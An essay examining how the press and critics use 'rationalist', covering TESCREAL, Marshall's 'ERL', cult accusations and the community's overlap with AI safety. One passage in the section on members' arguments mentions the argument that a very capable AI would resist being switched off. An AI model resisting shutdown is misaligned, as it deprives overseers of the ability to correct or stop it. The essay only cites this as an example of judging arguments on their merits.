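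"Formative years" in a subculture is also a vague description. It could mean running a meetup or going to a few parties, and it doesn't establish whether Coxon calls himself a rationalist now or where he got his views on AI. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which large models acquire most of their abilities, and that work may have made him worried. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, left Google in 2023 to speak about similar dangers, and he did not come to them through LessWrong. The community may still have influenced Coxon, but a reporter would need to ask him to find out.

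### Capitals, quotation marks and Chinese

Read is one of the few writers to explain why he capitalises the word. He does it to show that he means a particular contemporary community, not Enlightenment philosophy or the use of reason in general. Other publications capitalise the word without comment, put it in quotation marks or leave it plain.

| Article | Form of the word | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
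| Harper's, 2015 | Lower case, undefined | People from LessWrong and its institutes |
| *The New Yorker*, 2020 | Lower case | A subculture with a habit of open argument |
| *The New York Times*, 2021 | Capitalised, defined | A community centred on Slate Star Codex |
| Boing Boing, 2021 | Capitalised | Alexander, as a description of his writing |
| Bloomberg Businessweek, 2023 | Lower case | A group that overlaps with effective altruism |
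| Read, 2025 | Capitalised, defined | Many linked groups, including the Zizians |
| SFist, 2025 | Capitalised, described | A movement based in Berkeley |
| Leslie, 2025 | Lower case, defined | A San Francisco tech subculture |
| Talking Points Memo, 2026 | Quotation marks | One of three overlapping communities in AI |

These nine articles show no trend over time, and nine would be too few to establish one. How a writer styles the word is also a poor guide to their opinion of the group. Quotation marks can suggest "so-called", and Marshall does doubt the group's right to the term. But UnHerd's *Slate Star Codex vs NYT is a battle within the same faith* (2021) put them around "rationalist" while defending Scott Alexander against treatment it called vindictive. A capital can suggest respect, but Boing Boing used one in the dismissive phrase "Rationalist ramblings".

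A Chinese translator has fewer options, because Chinese has no capital letters. Huxiu calls the community 理性主义亚文化, "rationalist subculture". 理性主义 is the ordinary Chinese word for rationalism, including that of Descartes and Leibniz. The article's references to LessWrong and Yudkowsky make the meaning clear enough, but the page's keywords include 理性主义 on its own, and anyone who searches for it will also find the philosophers.

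The 2011 complaint that "-ism" sounds like a creed also applies to the translation. In Chinese, 理性 means reason or rationality, 主义 corresponds to "-ism", and 者 means a person, so the word for a rationalist, 理性主义者, contains "-ism". Huxiu avoids the problem in the title of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, which it translates as 理性之道, roughly "the way of reason". A phrase such as 理性社群, "rationality community", would avoid it in the group's name, though Chinese readers might find it less familiar.

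### What the short name saves and what it hides

Reporters need a name for these people, and "rationalist" is short. Members also use it for themselves, unlike "AI doomer" or "apocalyptic libertarian". "I myself am a rationalist," Brennan writes in Asterisk. When a member of the community challenged the wording of the 2025 *Times* article, Metz replied that his readers were laypeople who might have no experience of the industry or the community, and that his job was to boil things down for them. Writing for laypeople is a good reason to use a short name, but a weaker reason to let that name stand for a set of beliefs.

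The belief that journalists most often associate with rationalists is fear of AI. An opinion piece in the Catalan newspaper Ara puts the danger of uncontrolled superintelligent AI "at the center of their belief system". Huxiu calls the subculture 25 years old, counting from the AI institute that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, six years before Overcoming Bias. This emphasis on AI may be fair to Yudkowsky, who wanted clearer thinking partly so that people would take the danger seriously, but it fits his readers less well. Harper's reports a 2013 survey that asked 1,636 LessWrong readers which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out at least 90% of humanity before 2100. The most common answer was an engineered pandemic, followed by environmental collapse and then unfriendly AI. Opinions have probably shifted a good deal since then, but the people who gave other answers were LessWrong readers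 too.

The word also doesn't show how involved someone is. "A rationalist at an AI company" could be an engineer who enjoyed the Harry Potter story at university, or someone who has organised meetups for ten years and lives with four other members. A reporter who knows which it is can usually say so briefly, with a detail that readers can check, such as "She has posted on LessWrong since 2012".

Some people, such as the post-rationalists, reject the name. In *Rational Magic*, published in The New Atlantis, Tara Isabella Burton reports their complaint that counting malaria nets and reducing the risk from AI had crowded out parts of life that are harder to measure. Many of them still know rationalists and argue on the same websites, so a reporter who goes by friendships and browsing habits will call them rationalists years after they stopped using the word for themselves.

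## What do critics mean by "rationalists", and is the grouping fair?

Critics mostly mean the same people as journalists do, but they use the word as part of an accusation. Gebru and Torres count rationalism as one strand of a dangerous ideology. Others call the community a cult, or write as if it were the same thing as the field of AI safety. These charges are independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

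### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. They first used the acronym TESCREAL in 2023, in a draft of a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings radically with technology, and extropianism was their first organised movement. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far surpasses us, and modern cosmists hope to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

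The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between Gebru and Torres, Torres explains that they could hardly mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom without listing all the movements he was connected to. He was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked with the cosmist Ben Goertzel, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Repeating such a list for everyone in the paper was unmanageable.

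The paper also makes the much stronger claim that all seven movements descend from eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements are closely connected to it. Globaia's simplified guide to the paper gives the example of the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959. Many people also belong to several of the movements (Yudkowsky, for instance, was an active extropian in the 1990s), and the movements share rich backers such as Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Gebru and Torres also say that the old eugenicists' prejudices survive, pointing to a preoccupation with IQ and to leading figures who cite Charles Murray, a writer on race and intelligence, with approval.

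An idea's ancestry isn't enough to condemn it. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the concept of correlation, and that doesn't discredit statistics. The link from eugenics to rationalism also runs through transhumanism, which a rationalist doesn't have to accept. Gebru more or less grants this in the Truthdig conversation, where she says that the "real" part of the acronym (its last four letters) "does not have to be transhumanist". She thinks the common element is a utilitarian habit of maximising something. The claim about present-day prejudice is more serious, since it concerns living people and could be checked. But quotations from leading figures can't show how common those views are among other rationalists.

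The most common objection is that the acronym joins people who disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI will have blood on their hands. Gebru and Torres put both in the bundle. (Andreessen didn't seem to mind. According to Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, his Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList".)

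Brennan, who is a rationalist, admits that the concept gets something right. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law, though the parties seldom mention it. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres infers what everyone in a debate believes from the assumptions behind it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

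Gebru and Torres have an answer to this. Torres describes "doomers" and "accelerationists" as two schools of one movement. Both want a future of digital minds and space colonies, but they disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone first. That may be a fair description of what they hope for, but the disagreement determines whether someone wants to build the technology or ban it. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres much closer to Yudkowsky than Andreessen is. So the acronym is a better guide to someone's hopes for the distant future than to the laws they would support now.

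The quarrels have also become more open. In September 2026, Goertzel (2026) attacked what he calls the "doomer/ Effective-Altruist network" in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Torres had described him as the leading modern cosmist, and the acronym groups cosmists with effective altruists. Thiel funded the rationalist community for years, but Huxiu reports that he now places Yudkowsky among the legions of the Antichrist. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

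Another problem with the R is that rationalism and effective altruism are communities in Brennan's definitions, while most of the other letters stand for beliefs. You can tell whether someone is a longtermist from what they write about future generations. But a person can belong to the rationalist community by regularly attending meetups, even if they reject every other item in the acronym.

None of this has persuaded Torres to drop the term. In November 2026, Torres announced plans for a still unnamed "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoped it would influence the young progressives about to enter Congress (Torres, 2026, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*).

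### Marshall's "ERL"

Josh Marshall's column in Talking Points Memo groups only three movements, effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, which he calls "ERL". They are the movements behind the last four letters of TESCREAL. Leaving out transhumanism also leaves out most of the argument about eugenics. Marshall groups the three because people from these overlapping communities keep turning up in the AI world, especially among those who think AI will wipe out humanity.

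This is easier to defend, because it requires only that the groups share many people. Marshall goes further and calls at least the popular versions of ERL a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". Judging the beliefs requires a separate argument for each one, because someone who finds longtermism absurd may have no objection to Bayes' theorem or to buying malaria nets.

Marshall also complains about the name, saying he doesn't know how "the dorks operating under the 'rationalism' label" got exclusive rights to it. "Exclusive" is an exaggeration, since older senses, including the one associated with Descartes, are still in use. But a reader who first meets "rationalism" in an article about AI probably won't think of them, and may also assume that the group's critics are against reason. This helps the community, whether or not it wanted the advantage.

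### The cult charge

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that the community would not have to be much more cult-like to count as a cult. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking suggests that people arrive at this view because they associate perhaps five to ten traits with cults and begin to call a group "cult-y" when it has three or four, without clearly separating it from a group that has them all.

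The rationalist community does have some of the traits. Its members hold unusual beliefs about the end of the world, and many of them admire one founder. It also has a liturgy, the winter solstice ceremony. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes the one in December 2025, when nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall with a 28-person choir and the chandeliers went out one by one. Raymond Arnold, who founded the ceremony, has described his role in the community as "village priest".

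A village priest is not a cult leader, however, because cult leaders usually control their followers' lives. In Asterisk, Brennan writes that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from efforts to build the community, discourages social isolation and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Most respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey had never been to a meetup, which would be unusual in a cult. A few dozen people in Berkeley could still live in a far more closed world than the forum's readers do, so the claim that rationalists are a cult is least plausible when "rationalists" is used most broadly.

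A milder charge is that the community produces cults. In an interview listed on Play Podcasts, Max Read discusses how rationalism created the environment for the Zizians. Brennan agrees that the pattern needs explaining, and counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Leverage Research, for example, began with a theory of how people's goals and beliefs fit together. Its researchers questioned one another in long "debugging" sessions and used "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people. Many of them came to take the occult seriously, and the organisation broke into factions that fought each other with rituals.

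Brennan puts part of the blame on the Sequences, which seem to promise that people can learn an art of thinking better and use it to help save the world. This promise attracts people who want an authority to remake them. The community also admires people who "take ideas seriously", acting on whatever a belief implies, and who are willing to break rules to reach their goals. These habits helped rationalists take COVID-19 seriously early on, but they are dangerous in someone whose theory is wrong. People who have learned to distrust ordinary experts may also look for better ones. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

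The groups' daily activities also mattered. In the healthier groups, people learned to drive, wrote programs or cooked thirty eggs in a wok, so they regularly did things that could go wrong in obvious ways. Members of the worst groups spent up to ten hours at a time discussing each other's motives.

Brennan's account of how these groups went wrong is convincing, partly because most of the interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves caused the harm. That makes it harder for members to dismiss the groups as outsiders who happened to read LessWrong. But Brennan chose interviewees for their connection with such groups, and knew several of them personally, so we can't tell from the interviews whether rationalists form more cults than other people. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Someone would have to count the failed groups in a community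 of similar size and age, with similar rents, to find out, and nobody seems to have done so.

### Rationalists and AI safety

According to Duncan, "alumni" of the rationalist subculture work at the AI labs, safety institutes and charitable funders that decide what counts as AI safety. The word "alumni" is useful to a critic because it includes people who have left. It suggests that the community shaped them, but leaves open whether they still belong and how many of their colleagues have a different background.

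The community's influence on the field is hard to dispute. Rationalists were among the first to warn about AI, and Brennan says that a mostly rationalist team wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Gebru, a critic of the community, recalls in the Truthdig conversation that people with these worries were once on the fringe of AI research and easy to avoid, but that by 2023 she found them at the forefront of its funding. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video in which Yudkowsky appears as one of the "leading AI experts" he had consulted.

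People in the field can owe something to the rationalists without being rationalists themselves, just as a doctor who washes their hands owes something to Ignaz Semmelweis without being a member of his circle.

The title of Gyges (2026), *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, largely equates the field with rationalists rather than claiming only that they influence it. "Mostly" sounds like a claim about numbers, but Gyges describes everyone else who works on AI safety as "in effect, a smokescreen" for the core group. On that view, a survey that found few rationalists in the field would only show that the smokescreen was large, whereas a headcount should be able to refute a claim about membership.

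The available surveys are of little help in checking Gyges's claim about how many people in AI safety are rationalists, because most of them sample the rationalist community rather than the field. LessWrong's surveys, for example, can estimate how many of the forum's readers work on AI safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the community has 5,000 members, that 1,000 people work on AI safety, and that 300 people are in both groups. Then 6% of rationalists work on AI safety, while 30% of AI safety workers are rationalists. To find the second figure, someone would have to survey AI safety workers and ask separately whether they read LessWrong, go to its events and call themselves rationalists.

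Evidence about overlap with effective altruism has the same weakness. Critics can name people, donors and offices that the movements share, but a list of names doesn't show what proportion of either movement overlaps. Huxiu's summary of Duncan's argument refers to a core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances that includes both evaluators and the people they evaluate. Even if that number is right, it covers only people in important positions, not the whole field.

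Some critics now avoid the word "rationalist". Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, calls the rationalist community "the EA formation". Rao has had friends in the community for many years and certainly knows the difference between rationalists and effective altruists, but his readers may not. Scott Alexander once gave Rao a label too, drawing a map of the internet with Rao's blog in a corner marked "postrationalist".

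### Members and their arguments

Marshall doubts the people who are most worried about AI, but he writes in Talking Points Memo that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine." If a rationalist argues that a very capable AI would resist being switched off, the argument is good or bad because of its premises and logic, regardless of who makes it.

Critics can also use "rationalist" to describe a family of arguments rather than a group of people. An Effective Altruism Forum post whose title begins *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* describes someone who accepted "the rationalist and EA picture almost by default" for about a decade. The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity then persuaded them that the standard case for AI risk rests on a mistaken philosophy of knowledge. The post would be just as relevant to someone who held the same views without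 having met a rationalist.

Even people who are angry with each other tend to accept that they should settle disputes with reasonable arguments rather than personal attacks. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Alexander accused Pinker, a psychologist, of making personal attacks in the debate over AI. Pinker denied making any, did not defend their use, and said that his main contribution had been reasonable arguments.

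Membership matters more when people ask us to trust their judgment. According to Duncan, after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten. Outsiders can't check most of the basis for such an estimate, so they have to consider who is giving it and whether others reached it independently.

Suppose a researcher is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. If five researchers reached that view independently, we should multiply our odds that the danger is real by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243. If four of them took it from the fifth, we should multiply by only 3. Most real cases are somewhere in between, but for people who read the same essays when they were young and now socialize together, the right multiplier is probably closer to 3 than they think.

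The same reasoning applies to Goertzel's claim that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined the labs. If the claim is true, Coxon's fear is weaker evidence of what he saw there than it would be if the work had changed his mind. His earlier views don't affect whether his arguments are correct.

Critics have interests too. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build the kind of AI that Coxon fears. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI, though he grants that well-funded safety groups also deserve scepticism. Financial interests can be a reason to check someone's work, but they don't show whether it is wrong.

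To address the conflicts of interest, Huxiu's summary recommends compulsory disclosure, independent replication and outside oversight. None of these requires deciding who is a rationalist. If a safety evaluator shares a house with someone who works at the company whose model they are testing, the public should know that, even if neither person has any connection to LessWrong.
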